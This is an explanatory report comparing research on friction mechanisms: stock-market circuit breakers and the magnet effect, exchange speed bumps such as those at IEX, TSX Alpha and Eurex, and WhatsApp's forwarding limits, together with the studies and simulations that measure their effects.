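On 4 January, the market was open for less than seven minutes between the halt and the closure. On 7 January, it was open for about one minute between the two, and for only around 13 minutes all day. The regulator suspended the rule that day, effective 8 January. The rule had been in force for four trading days, during which the stock market lost more than 10 percent of its value.

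When trading resumed after each halt, the second threshold was only two percentage points away, and sellers knew that reaching it would lock them in until the next day. Sellers on 7 January had seen this happen three days earlier. The speed of the second fall fits the magnet effect well but doesn't prove it, because whatever caused the first 5 percent fall could also have caused the next 2 percent.

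Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, examined minute-by-minute trading of CSI 300 futures. They compared the four days under the rule with the ten trading days before it. To exclude the effects of the halt itself, they left out any trading after the first threshold was reached, so their results cover the approach to 5 percent but not the faster fall to 7.

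They found a magnet effect only in jumps, which are price changes too abrupt to count as ordinary volatility. For each percentage point that the index moved towards the threshold, the chance of a jump in the next minute rose by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.6 percent. The price didn't become more likely to fall as the threshold approached. Even very close to it, the futures fell in only about half of the following minutes. Ordinary volatility didn't rise significantly either. Demand for immediate trades increased near the threshold, while the supply of waiting orders stayed about the same. That could explain the jumps, since a sudden large order would more often use up the best available offers.

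Jian and colleagues also examined a period without circuit breakers that included a move large enough to have triggered a halt. In that period, distance to the hypothetical threshold had no significant effect on jumps. This makes it less likely that large price falls alone make jumps more common. But the main estimate rests on only ten jumps in 624 minutes, modeled with 15 explanatory variables. A statistical method designed for rare events gave similar results, as did data for one of two other futures contracts, but the effect was not significant for the other.

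An approaching halt may have made some shares rise faster. Since 1996, most individual Chinese shares have also had a daily price limit of 10 percent up or down. Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, found a magnet effect in both the index and individual shares. They also studied a small group of shares that rose to their upper limits while the rest of the market was collapsing. By one measure, the pull of the upper limit was six times as strong when the index was within 3 percent of a market-wide halt, though the group was too small for the exact multiple to mean much. Like sellers, buyers may have hurried because a halt would have stopped them from trading.

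Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, extended the analysis to spillovers between Chinese A shares, which trade in yuan, and B shares, which trade in foreign currency. They concluded that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices to information and contributed to higher volatility and more speculation. They linked the magnet effect to unequal information and to an imbalance between buy and sell orders, in a market dominated by individual investors.

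Researchers who used data from 2015 reached the opposite conclusion. The CSI 300 moved at least 5 percent from its previous close on 33 separate occasions that year, and they found no tendency for it to continue to 7 percent. They argued that China still needed a circuit breaker. But there was no circuit breaker in 2015, so nobody had a reason to hurry before a closure, and the result can't show that the magnet effect was absent in January 2016. If anything, it makes that month's rapid falls from 5 to 7 percent look more unusual.

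A regulator relying on the same data could misjudge a threshold. The 33 spells lasted 1,767 minutes in total, about 3 percent of the year's trading time, and the Chinese exchanges had used the 2015 data to design and test their rule. Chen, Petukhov and Wang warn against using data this way, because prices from a period without a circuit breaker don't include the selling that the circuit breaker itself will cause. Halts therefore look rarer in the data than they will be.

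### Markets that slow down near the limit

The evidence from halts in single securities covers far more cases. Many European exchanges use volatility interruptions, which stop continuous trading in a security when the next trade would fall outside a set range around a reference price. The exchange then usually holds a short auction. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 of these interruptions on two major European trading venues.

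Trading became less aggressive, less frequent and less volatile as prices approached the trigger. When prices were falling, they recovered slightly before the interruption began. This held whether or not high-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, were very active.

Clapham compared published and secret price limits and found the same slowdown in trading before both. Traders can rush to beat a limit only if they know roughly where it is, so a strong magnet effect should have made trading speed up more before published limits than before secret ones. The comparison also suggests that the slowdown wasn't caused by traders knowing a halt was coming. Price moves may just have been losing momentum by the time they reached the limit. Experienced traders may be able to guess a secret limit, which would make the results for the two kinds of limit more alike, but that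 wouldn't explain why trading slowed before both.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*, also found that prices slowed as they neared the daily limits on individual Chinese shares. They used trading data on all A shares from 2000 to 2011. For each day on which a share hit its limit, they estimated whether the next trade became more likely to move towards the limit as the price got closer. They concluded that the cooling effect was stronger for falling shares than for rising ones, and inferred that institutions and professional individual investors contributed to it.

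The cooling was modest by some measures. In falling markets, the average price change per trade rose from 0.127 percent at the sixteenth-last trade before a lower limit to 0.150 percent at the ninth-last, then fell only to 0.141 percent at the last. Trades also became smaller near the limit, which Wan and colleagues thought might mean that small investors were rushing in. If so, this would fit a magnet effect better than cooling.

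In the United States, Hautsch and Horvath found evidence for both sides of the theoretical argument. They compared 1,513 five-minute pauses in Nasdaq stocks between June 2010 and June 2014 with large price moves in the same stocks before the pauses existed. This comparison lets them judge what would have happened without a pause better than most studies can.

Volatility and trading volume were higher before a pause than in the comparison cases and stayed higher for up to 30 minutes afterwards. Bid-ask spreads also widened. But before the pause started, traders began to place more orders against the direction of the price move. They did this only when the rule was in force, which supports Kyle's idea that protection encourages people to step in. The pauses tended to break the price trend.

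As a halt approaches, sellers hurry to trade and some buyers step in, so the price can swing more widely in both directions without falling faster overall. A study that measures only volatility would count this as a magnet effect, while one that measures the direction of prices might not.

### Why the findings differ

Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, found inconsistent results across the research. They point to differences between exchanges' rules and to the rarity of market-wide halts. They also note that many early studies used daily prices, which can't show a rush lasting a few minutes, but the more detailed studies still disagree.

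| Study | Type of limit | How long traders may be stuck | Trading close to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | US market-wide halt | 15 minutes at first | More volatile and busier |
| Jian and colleagues | Chinese market-wide halt | 15 minutes, then the rest of the day | More jumps, no clear change in trend |
| Hautsch and Horvath | Nasdaq single-stock pause | 5 minutes | More volatile, with more orders against the trend |
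| Clapham | European volatility interruption | A short auction | Slower and calmer |
| Wan and colleagues | Chinese single-stock price limit | Until someone trades at the limit price | Somewhat calmer |

The length of a halt should matter, because it determines L, the cost of getting stuck. A fund that has to sell by the close loses little if an auction delays it for a few minutes, but it misses its deadline if the market closes for the day. The basic model by Chen and colleagues assumes a closure that lasts until the end of the day, so it describes China's 7 percent threshold better than a 15-minute halt or a European interruption. *Managing excess volatility* (Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, 2017) also found that shorter interruptions did more to achieve their goals. But length can't be the whole explanation, because there was extra volatility before Nasdaq's five-minute pauses, while Chinese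 shares cooled near price limits that could trap a seller for the rest of the day.

The number of securities that stop trading may help explain this. When a single share hits its limit, a fund that needs cash can sell other shares. A market-wide halt removes that option, so investors have more reason to sell before it begins.

The position of the thresholds matters too. China's second threshold was only two percentage points below the first, compared with six in the United States and seven in South Korea, where the KOSPI's ten halts in 2026 never led to an early closure. A given threshold is also easier to reach in a more volatile market. A 5 percent fall is exceptional in a market that typically moves 1 percent a day, but only twice the usual move in one that typically moves 2.5 percent. Hui Chen, one of the model's authors, told Vereckey that volatile markets such as China's need wider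 thresholds than the US market does.

A tight threshold may also make selling early less risky. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, model investors who may suddenly need cash either now or later. Some who don't need it yet sell now to get ahead of the others. Normally this is risky, because a crowd of early sellers drives down the price they all receive. A nearby threshold limits that loss, since trading stops before the price can fall much further. If a later need for cash is unlikely but possible, a threshold that is too tight therefore encourages people to sell early. If a later need is moderately likely, many people would sell early in any case, and a tight threshold is best because it stops them. If many investors need cash now, a loose threshold is best because it lets them trade. A regulator would have to estimate these probabilities for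 its own market, and they can change within days.

Differences between traders are a less convincing explanation. Individual investors, who may be more prone to rush, dominate the Chinese market, yet Wan and colleagues found cooling there, and Jian and colleagues found a magnet effect a few years later. The rules certainly differed between the two studies, and the investors may have too.

Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling may depend more on uncertainty about what a share is worth than on who owns it. Experimenters can test this in laboratory markets by running the same market with and without a halt. In one such experiment, the halt led some groups to sell earlier, but only when participants had unreliable information about the asset's value, as traders usually do in a real crisis. When participants had better information, the halt didn't change when they sold, and it left them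 better off.

A magnet effect seems to be a danger mainly when a small further fall would trigger a long, market-wide closure. But China's rule had all of these features and operated for only four days, so its failure doesn't show which of them caused the damage. Short halts in single securities seem much safer. They may add some volatility beforehand, as on Nasdaq, but the European evidence gives little reason to think that they pull prices down.

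### Halting on volatility instead of price

Exchanges could reduce the magnet effect by basing halts on volatility instead of a fixed price. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2024), in *Price dynamics with circuit breakers*, model a market in which investors constantly estimate the chance of a halt and trade accordingly. With an ordinary price threshold, volatility in the model rises near the threshold and the price is pulled towards it. These side effects are milder when the exchange stops trading at a set level of volatility.

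Suppose an exchange measures volatility by squaring each one-minute price change from the past half hour, adding up the squares and taking the square root. It halts trading if the result exceeds 0.5 percent. An index that falls by 0.02 percent every minute loses 7 percent in just under six hours, but its volatility is only about 0.11 percent, so trading continues. If the index instead loses 2 percent in five minutes after a quiet spell, volatility reaches about 0.89 percent and trading halts. Under this rule, trading would continue through a long, orderly decline but stop during a sudden plunge, even a fairly small one.

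A halt would no longer be tied to a particular price, so investors could keep selling gradually in a slow decline. But they could still see volatility rising and rush to sell before it reached the trigger, which would raise volatility further. Lera and colleagues find that their design reduces the problem, and they describe the design as a first step.

A volatility trigger also can't distinguish panic from important news. When a government publishes unexpected inflation or employment figures, prices should move quickly. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied E-mini futures around such announcements. When dynamic circuit breakers, which respond to rapid price changes, stopped trading immediately after the news, prices then systematically missed the level that the news justified, mostly by overshooting it. A volatility trigger could cause similar halts, because a sudden, justified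 price change also raises volatility.

Regulators could instead look for signs that trading itself has broken down. Sifat and Mohamad describe economist Ananth Madhavan's 1992 proposal to tie the trigger to recent trading volume and bid-ask spreads, and to switch to periodic auctions instead of stopping trade. Hui Chen also wants regulators to look for direct evidence of disorder. He saw no obvious signs of it as the S&P 500 approached its threshold in March 2020, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. A trigger based on such evidence would be harder for traders to predict, which should weaken the magnet effect, but it would also be harder to understand. Winkelmann and Yao write that simple, transparent rules are attractive but can stop prices from adjusting to news when it arrives.

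## Speed bumps on exchanges

A speed bump delays individual orders but, unlike a trading halt, lets other trading continue. Exchanges use speed bumps mainly to change who wins when a trader's computer races to trade at an outdated price before the quoting firm's computer can cancel the quote.

### The race for an outdated price

A market maker is a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell a security and earns the difference between its two prices. Suppose one offers to buy a share at $10.00 and sell up to 1,000 at $10.02. Then news arrives that makes the share worth $10.10. The market maker's computer sends a cancellation, while a faster trader's computer sends an order to buy at $10.02. Economists call the faster trader a sniper.

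If the sniper's order reaches the exchange 50 microseconds (millionths of a second) after the news and the market maker's cancellation arrives after 60, the sniper gets the shares. It gains 8 cents on each, or $80 in all, at the market maker's expense. The table shows what happens if the exchange adds a 350-microsecond delay.

| | Buy order takes effect | Cancellation takes effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
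| No delay | 50 microseconds | 60 microseconds | Sniper gains $80 |
| Symmetric delay | 400 microseconds | 410 microseconds | Sniper gains $80 |
| Asymmetric delay that spares cancellations | 400 microseconds | 60 microseconds | Market maker cancels in time |

The symmetric delay doesn't change the order of the two messages, because it adds the same time to both. The asymmetric delay gives the market maker a head start, which protects even a fairly slow firm if its cancellation arrives within 400 microseconds of the news.

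Ordinary investors pay for sniping through wider bid-ask spreads. If the market maker loses 8 cents a share to a sniper once for every 40 ordinary trades of the same size, it has to earn an extra 0.2 cents a share on each of those trades to make up the loss. In *Securing Passive Liquidity*, Le Moign (2024) cites research by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, who found that these races accounted for 22 percent of daily trading volume in the FTSE 100, an index of large UK companies. They estimated that eliminating the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 percent.

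Baldauf and Mollner (2019), in *Asymmetric speed bumps*, add that snipers profit from information they did nothing to produce. This leaves less profit for investors who do costly research, so prices reflect less of that research. Their model supports asymmetric delays. Market makers, many of them high-frequency traders themselves, would benefit first, but Baldauf and Mollner expect competition to make them pass on at least some of the benefit by quoting better prices.

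### How IEX's symmetric delay protects some orders

The US exchange IEX delays incoming messages and its replies by 350 microseconds each. WatersTechnology's *IEX Hits Back at NYSE, Nasdaq* describes the 61-kilometre connection that produces the delay. The delay applies to everyone's messages, including cancellations, so by the arithmetic in the table it should protect nobody.

IEX's speed bump protects pegged orders, whose prices the exchange automatically keeps in line with the best prices across the market. Suppose the best bid elsewhere is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02, and an investor has a pegged order on IEX to buy at the midpoint, $10.01. Bad news then lowers those prices to $9.90 and $9.92. A sniper who sees this sends IEX an order to sell at $10.01, but the order takes 350 microseconds to get through. IEX doesn't delay its own price updates, so by the time the sniper's order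 arrives, IEX has already moved the investor's order to $9.91.

An ordinary order with a fixed price gets no such protection, because its owner's cancellation has to wait as long as the sniper's order. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023) therefore classifies IEX's delay as asymmetric in practice. The distinction matters because hidden orders that the exchange updates automatically make up most of the trading on IEX, according to Greenwich Associates.

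IEX began as a private trading venue in 2013 and became a national exchange in 2016, moving stocks over in alphabetical order by ticker symbol. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, used this schedule as a natural experiment. A ticker's place in the alphabet has little to do with how the stock trades, so stocks that had not yet moved were a good comparison group for those that had.

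Hu found that trading costs fell on average, and fell more for stocks that had previously traded heavily on IEX. Le Moign puts the reduction in spreads at 1.8 to 2.9 basis points (hundredths of a percent of the price). Market makers also lost less when trading with faster or better-informed traders, a problem known as adverse selection. Price discovery, meaning how well prices absorb information, improved on average, but in stocks with heavy IEX trading, successive price changes became more closely related, which can be a sign that prices adjust less efficiently.

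This is good evidence about IEX's change of status but weaker evidence about the delay, because IEX already used the delay when it was a private venue. Becoming an exchange also changed other things, such as generally preventing other venues from trading at a worse price while IEX displayed a better one. IEX handles only about 2.1 percent of US trading, according to Aramian and Comerton-Forde, so it is also hard to predict what would happen if a large exchange adopted the same design.

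### The dispute over TSX Alpha

The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha relaunched on 21 September 2015 with a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). It had originally proposed 5 to 25 milliseconds, according to the Ontario Securities Commission's *Notice of Approval of Proposed Changes to Alpha Exchange Inc* (2015). Market makers could place and cancel "post-only" orders without the delay if the orders were large enough. Post-only orders execute only when someone else trades against them.

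This design protected market makers from snipers, but it also helped them avoid trading with genuine investors. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 3,000 shares and sees 1,000 on offer at the best price on each of three exchanges, one of which is Alpha. Its software normally times the three orders to arrive together, but it can't do so when Alpha's delay is random. If the order to Alpha arrives late, the market maker there sees the trades on the other two exchanges, infers that a large buyer is active and cancels its offer. The fund then has to pay more for its last 1,000 shares. A small investor who buys 200 shares on Alpha alone gives the market maker no such warning.

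*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017; not the Hui Chen of the circuit-breaker model) found that this happened often. When a burst of trading used up the best price, traders obtained 85 percent of the shares on offer on Alpha before its relaunch and 34 percent afterward. Market makers on other exchanges faced more of the large orders that Alpha's market makers avoided, and their losses from adverse selection rose by 0.21 to 0.31 cents a share.

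Across the four main exchanges, quoted spreads widened by 0.24 cents, from an average of about 3.5 cents. The effective spread, which measures what traders pay relative to the midpoint, widened by 0.17 cents. The number of shares on offer at the best price rose by about 17 percent, but many of the extra shares disappeared when traders tried to buy them.

Competition didn't lead Alpha's market makers to offer better prices, although Baldauf and Mollner had expected it to. Chen, Foley and colleagues explain that the market makers get their warning from trades on other exchanges. If Alpha alone has the best price, orders go there first and its market makers get no warning, so they do better by matching the best price than by improving on it.

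By contrast, researchers from Canada's investment industry regulator and central bank found no material change in trading costs across the market (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018, *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*). They found weak evidence that effective spreads had narrowed by 0.6 basis points from an average of about 13.5. The average trade also became about 5 percent larger, which they attribute to Alpha's minimum size for exempt orders.

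| | Chen, Foley and colleagues | Anderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public records from four exchanges with over 90 percent of trading | Regulatory records from every Canadian venue |
| Stocks | 232 | 240, matched to 207 US stocks |
| Main comparison | Ten weeks before and after the relaunch | Change relative to US stocks, leaving out a month around the relaunch |
| Effective spreads | Wider by 0.17 cents | No clear change, perhaps slightly narrower |

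The disputed effect is small. Le Moign converts the increase that Chen, Foley and colleagues found to 0.6 basis points, which is the same size as the possible decrease in the other study and less than 5 percent of the average spread. With an effect this small, the choice of data and comparison group can change whether a study finds an increase or a decrease.

Anderson and colleagues point out that their data cover all venues and identify the trading desk behind each order, so they can see where small investors' orders went. Chen, Foley and colleagues had to infer this from how orders were spread across exchanges. That inference is reliable only if brokers kept splitting orders as before, but frequent users of Alpha reduced the share of orders they sent to several exchanges at once. Anderson and colleagues also subtract changes in US stocks, which removes any widening of spreads that affected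 both countries. This probably doesn't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because Chen, Foley and colleagues checked theirs against US stocks too.

Alpha's new fees make both studies harder to interpret. Most exchanges charge traders who accept an offer and reward those who post one. Alpha had charged traders 0.10 cents a share for accepting an offer, but after the relaunch it paid them 0.18 cents and charged the firms that posted offers. The payment attracted brokers with small customers while the delay made large orders easier to avoid. The exchange's owner also closed a sister venue, and brokers no longer had a specific duty to honour Alpha's quotes. Anderson and colleagues estimate the combined effect of these changes, so their result doesn't show that the delay alone was harmless.

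Chen, Foley and colleagues tried to isolate the delay's effect by comparing Alpha with CX-2, an exchange with almost the same fees but no speed bump. When Alpha had no exempt orders at the best price, net trading costs on the two exchanges were nearly the same. When it did, the share of its offers that disappeared before a trade was almost 59 percentage points higher relative to CX-2. This strongly suggests that the delay, not the fees, let market makers avoid large orders. The evidence that the delay raised costs for the whole market is weaker, because it compares the periods before and after a relaunch that changed several things at once.

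The provincial regulator reviewed the evidence in 2018, and its staff were "unable to conclude" that the changes had harmed the market enough to justify new rules, Investment Executive reported.

In July 2023, Alpha replaced its random delay, which had hurt large investors, with a fixed delay of 1 millisecond. TSX confirmed that large post-only orders would remain exempt. An investor's software can now send its order to Alpha 1 millisecond before its orders to other exchanges, so that they all arrive together. A sniper reacting to news still has to wait, because it can't send its order before the news comes out.

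In its own analysis, TSX (2023) reported that institutions' success rate on Alpha rose from 75 to 87 percent and small investors' from 86 to 91 percent. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 34 percent, which covers only trading that used up all the orders at the best price. Prices also moved against market makers more often just after a trade, as one would expect if they received fewer warnings. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Amendment to Order Processing Delay* (2023) records Scotiabank's objection that smaller dealers without well-timed software might be at a disadvantage. Alpha replied that those dealers would get the same results as before.

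### Eurex's fixed delay

The German derivatives exchange Eurex introduced Europe's first asymmetric speed bump in June 2019. It delayed orders in French stock options by 3 milliseconds if they would trade immediately against an existing quote. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. Many French options also trade on a rival exchange, Euronext, so Le Moign could compare the two exchanges before and after the change.

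Spreads on Eurex narrowed relative to Euronext between the two months before the speed bump and the two months after. The paper's text reports a 15.9 percent fall in quoted spreads, but its table of estimates implies a fall of 1.6 percentage points of the option's price, so the larger figure looks like a misplaced decimal point. Effective spreads narrowed by 0.6 percentage points. High-frequency trading, which Le Moign estimated by looking for trades within ten microseconds of each other, also fell.

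Eurex's trading volume fell by about 5 percent relative to Euronext in the same period, a cost to an exchange that earns fees on each trade. In a longer comparison, options that investors could also trade on Euronext had narrower quoted spreads on Eurex and 17 percent more contracts on offer at the best price. Options available only on Eurex attracted fewer fast traders, but their liquidity didn't improve significantly. The French financial regulator, the AMF, also found better liquidity but no significant effect on volume, and thought the delay's long-term benefits were still unproven.

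Liquidity also improved on Euronext, which had no speed bump. Its quoted spreads narrowed almost as much, and the number of contracts at the best price rose by 24 percent. The model in *Order Flow Segmentation, Liquidity and Price Discovery* (Brolley and Cimon, 2017) had predicted that informed traders would move to the exchange without a delay and that liquidity there would get worse.

Le Moign suggests that new participants made Euronext more competitive. But the longer study used options traded only on Euronext as its benchmark, and these are options on different companies' shares. If trading conditions for the companies with options on both exchanges improved for some other reason, the speed bump would seem to have helped both exchanges. The results are encouraging for Eurex, but they are weaker evidence that its delay also helped Euronext.

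Eurex may have avoided Alpha's difficulties partly because its delay was fixed, so investors could allow for it. Eurex and Euronext contracts also aren't interchangeable, even when they depend on the same share, so an investor has less reason to send matching orders to both exchanges. Market makers on Alpha got their warning from such orders.

### Less spending on speed

Speed bumps might also reduce how much trading firms spend trying to outpace each other. Firms keep these budgets secret, so Khapko and Zoican (*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, 2019) set up a laboratory market. They recruited 56 management students at the University of Toronto, who played in groups of three over 32 rounds. In each round, the first player whose order reached the market won 100 experimental coins, unless a computerised market maker cancelled its outdated quote first.

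Before the race, each player received 10 or 20 coins and could spend any number of them on speed. A player who spent nothing had an average delay of five seconds, the same as the market maker. Spending everything cut the average to between half a second and two seconds, depending on the technology the researchers assigned to the group.

Without a speed bump, players spent 75 percent of their coins on speed. Asymmetric speed bumps reduced this spending by 20 percent, while symmetric ones had little effect. Lengthening an asymmetric delay by two seconds reduced spending by about another 8 percent. Players kept spending because the delay helped only the market maker, and extra speed was still just as useful for beating other players.

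The theory also suggested that random delays might encourage spending on speed, since a lucky draw could put a fast player ahead of rivals, but the experiment found no significant difference between random and fixed delays. Students making choices over 32 rounds may respond differently from firms that have spent years building networks, so the direction of the effects is more informative than the exact percentages.

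### Replacing the race with frequent auctions

In 2015, Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough solution called frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them all at a single price, much as it does when it reopens a stock after a halt. Traders gain no advantage by submitting their orders earlier than others within the same interval.

Suppose an exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds and the news from the earlier example arrives in the middle of an interval. The market maker needs only 60 microseconds to cancel, so it easily withdraws its $10.02 offer before the auction. If it fails to react, several snipers try to buy the 1,000 shares. The highest bidder gets them, so competition pushes the price up towards $10.10 and the market maker loses little. The sniper's 10-microsecond lead matters only if the news arrives in a 10-microsecond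 window just before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of each interval.

Batch auctions remove almost all the reward for being slightly faster, while an asymmetric delay leaves snipers racing each other for any quote that a market maker is slow to cancel. Khapko and Zoican cite a laboratory study in which frequent auctions improved liquidity compared with continuous trading. However, exchanges and traders would have to rebuild much of their technology to adopt batch auctions. Baldauf and Mollner prefer speed bumps because they are a small change to a system that people depend on.

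Aquis, a European exchange, found a simpler way to stop sniping. In 2016 it banned trading firms from accepting other traders' quotes when trading for their own account. Aramian and Comerton-Forde compare the ban to an infinite delay and cite a study that found spreads on Aquis were 11 percent narrower afterward, with no harm to other exchanges.

### Too short for people to act

A blink takes about a tenth of a second, according to *Research proposes a virtual speed bump for lightning-fast markets* (2019). About 285 of IEX's delays would fit in that time. Alpha's longest delay was 3 milliseconds, and even the 25 milliseconds it first proposed would have been a quarter of a blink.

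Such delays can therefore only change which machine acts first. The market maker's program can use a head start because it is already set to cancel its quote when prices elsewhere move, but it cannot determine whether they moved for a good reason. If a false report pushes other prices up, a speed bump gives the program time to cancel a correct quote and replace it with a wrong one.

The betting exchange Betfair is a partial exception, because it delays bets during live events by several seconds. Its customers offer odds to each other, and without the delay, someone who sees a goal first could bet at odds that are out of date. The delay is about as long as the 2010 futures pause, which can be enough time for a person watching the match to notice the goal and withdraw an offer.

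In *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality*, Brown and Yang studied changes in the length of Betfair's delay, which had been in force for more than a decade. They report that longer delays narrowed spreads and increased the money on offer, and that customers placed orders more often and traded more. A delay of several seconds can therefore make a market more attractive. But many Betfair customers also trade through programs, so the improvement may have come mostly from better protection against faster bettors, as on stock exchanges, rather than from people using the time to correct their own offers.

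## Forwarding limits in messaging apps

A forwarding limit makes people do more work rather than wait. Someone can still send a message to 20 chats, but has to repeat the same few taps several times. The best-studied example is WhatsApp, which has more than two billion users.

### Counting forwards without reading messages

A public social network can review a fast-growing post and label or remove it. WhatsApp cannot do this because its messages are encrypted, so it restricts how messages spread instead, as Liu, Rahimian and Garimella explain in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*.

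Each WhatsApp message contains a hidden counter that goes up by one with every forward, according to WABetaInfo, a website that tracks changes to the app. The counter doesn't record who wrote or forwarded the message. When it reaches five, WhatsApp labels the message "Forwarded many times" and applies its strictest forwarding limit.

The counter measures the length of one chain, not the total number of copies. In the doctoral thesis *Activism and Misinformation on WhatsApp*, Melo (2022) points out that each branch of a forwarded message has its own count. If someone forwards a new photo to five friends and each recipient forwards it to five new people, the fifth round produces 3,125 copies. These are the first to get the label and the strictest limit, after 780 people have already received the photo without either.

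### From 256 chats to one

Early versions of WhatsApp let users forward a message to 256 chats at once. The company cut the limit to 20 chats and then to five in 2018 and 2019. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, it limited messages labeled "Forwarded many times" to one chat at a time.

Another restriction came in 2022 with Communities, a feature that links related groups. BuzzFeed News reported that users could pass on a forwarded message to only one group at a time, down from five. They can still send it to up to four individual chats as well. A message that nobody has forwarded yet can go to five groups.

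WhatsApp also raised its maximum group size from 256 members in 2019 to 1,024 in 2022. In November 2026 it raised the limit again, to 1,500, including for groups within communities, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out larger group chats with 1500 members* (2026). The table shows how many people a single forward can reach if every group is full.

| Type of message | Limit in 2026 | Maximum reach, January 2019 | Maximum reach, November 2026 |
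|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet forwarded | Five chats | 1,280 | 7,500 |
| Forwarded one to four times | Five chats, only one of them a group | 1,280 | 1,504 |
| Forwarded five or more times | One chat | 1,280 | 1,500 |

Despite the tighter limits, someone in the largest groups can now send a new message to more people in one step than in 2018, because groups can be larger. In 2018, 20 full groups had 5,120 members. Most groups are far smaller than the maximum, however, with a median of 104 members in the Indian data that Liu and colleagues analysed.

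### Simulating the limits

*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) uses a computer model to estimate how much forwarding limits slow a message down. The researchers joined public political groups through invitation links and collected the images members posted around elections in three countries.

| | Brazil | India | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
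| Groups | 414 | 5,839 | 217 |
| Users | 17,465 | 362,739 | 8,388 |
| Different images | 258,000 | 509,000 | 16,000 |

Most WhatsApp conversations are private, so these groups aren't typical. But Fabrício Benevenuto, one of the researchers, told Poynter (2019) that they form "a sort of backbone" for the network, because activists in them pass messages on to private groups.

The model treats a false message like an infection. Everyone starts out susceptible, meaning they haven't seen the message. When it arrives in a group, all the members become exposed. Some then become infected, meaning they forward it to other groups they belong to. The process repeats in rounds.

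Three numbers control the spread: virality (α), exposure (β) and the forward limit (φ), which is the maximum number of groups an infected user can send the message to. The paper's definitions of α and β overlap, but the equations in Melo's thesis separate them:

dS/dt = −βIS, dE/dt = βIS − αE, dI/dt = αE

S, E and I are the susceptible, exposed and infected users. β determines how quickly infected users expose others, and α determines how quickly exposed users start forwarding. The equations leave out φ, which the simulation applies separately to each user's groups.

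With α and β both set to 0.1, the message reached the whole connected network within about 60 rounds under limits of 5, 20 and 256, and the lower limits slowed it only slightly. The researchers then varied α from 0.001 to 1 and measured how long the message took to reach every user. The body of the paper reports that limits slow the spread by one order of magnitude, but the conclusion gives a delay of up to two orders compared with the original limit of 256. A rumour that would otherwise reach everyone in a day would take ten days by the first figure and up to 100 days by the second.

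Both figures may exaggerate the benefit, because the time needed to infect every user depends on the last few people, who are the hardest to reach. Most users may see the message long before then.

In the thesis's data, the choice between forwarding limits of 5, 20 and 256 chats mattered mainly in India, where some users belonged to more than 300 of the groups studied. In Brazil and Indonesia, few people were in more than five, so a limit of five rarely restricted them. These data probably understate the limits' effect, because the researchers could see only the groups they had joined, and a user who appeared in two of those may have had dozens of other chats.

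In the simulation, a forwarding limit of one substantially slowed the spread in all three countries. This is encouraging for WhatsApp's April 2020 rule, but the simulation applied the limit from the start, whereas WhatsApp applies it only after a message has been forwarded five times.

The finding that a highly viral message eventually reaches everyone depends on the basic model's assumption that nobody loses interest or learns that the message is false. Under that assumption, the message keeps spreading until it runs out of connected users, so a forwarding limit can change only the speed. If messages go stale, slowing their spread should also reduce the number of people they reach.

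In another version, Melo and colleagues gave messages a limited lifetime. A message that lasted 100 rounds exposed more than half of users, and one that lasted 150 infected almost all of them. But they ran this version only with a forwarding limit of five, so it doesn't show how much a lower limit would reduce a message's reach.

Large groups can also make the limit less important. Melo's thesis repeated the basic simulation with 49 Brazilian groups on Telegram, which allows forwarding to only one chat at a time but has groups of up to 200,000 people. Changing the limit made little difference there, because a single share could expose thousands of users.

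### The window for correction

The April 2020 limit was meant to slow viral messages, "giving truth a chance to catch up with falsehoods", as MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020) put it. In their simulation, Melo and colleagues found a suitable window for intervening at around 50 rounds, when many users had seen the message but not yet forwarded it. Disabling forwarding for that message then could have prevented much of the remaining spread, but the window, like any delay, is useful only if someone acts during it.

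To estimate how long the window might last, the researchers ran another version in which each round stood for one minute. Users waited before forwarding, and in some runs the waiting times came from the real gaps between posts of the same image. In one of these runs, 60 percent of users in India had seen the message within 200 minutes. In Brazil, about half were infected after two days, and in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to infect 80 percent.

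The Indian figure is doubtful. More than half of the gaps between posts there were ten minutes or shorter, compared with a fifth in the other two countries, and the researchers found more automated, spam-like posting. They also monitored far more groups in India and so caught more of the posts, which makes the gaps look shorter. And the time between two people's posts doesn't show how long either of them waited.

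WhatsApp can't use the window in the way the simulation suggests, because it doesn't know which messages are false. *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020) proposed starting with images that fact-checkers have already debunked, and either labelling them or restricting their forwarding. A user's phone can read the decrypted image, so the app could compare it with a list of debunked images without telling the company what the user received. According to the paper, this approach can help only to a certain degree and depends on outside fact-checkers.

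Existing fact-checks could cover a considerable share of misinformation. Melo cites a study in which Reis and colleagues found that fact-checkers had already debunked more than 40 percent of the misinformation shared in the WhatsApp groups studied. Someone would still have to check the rest while it was spreading.

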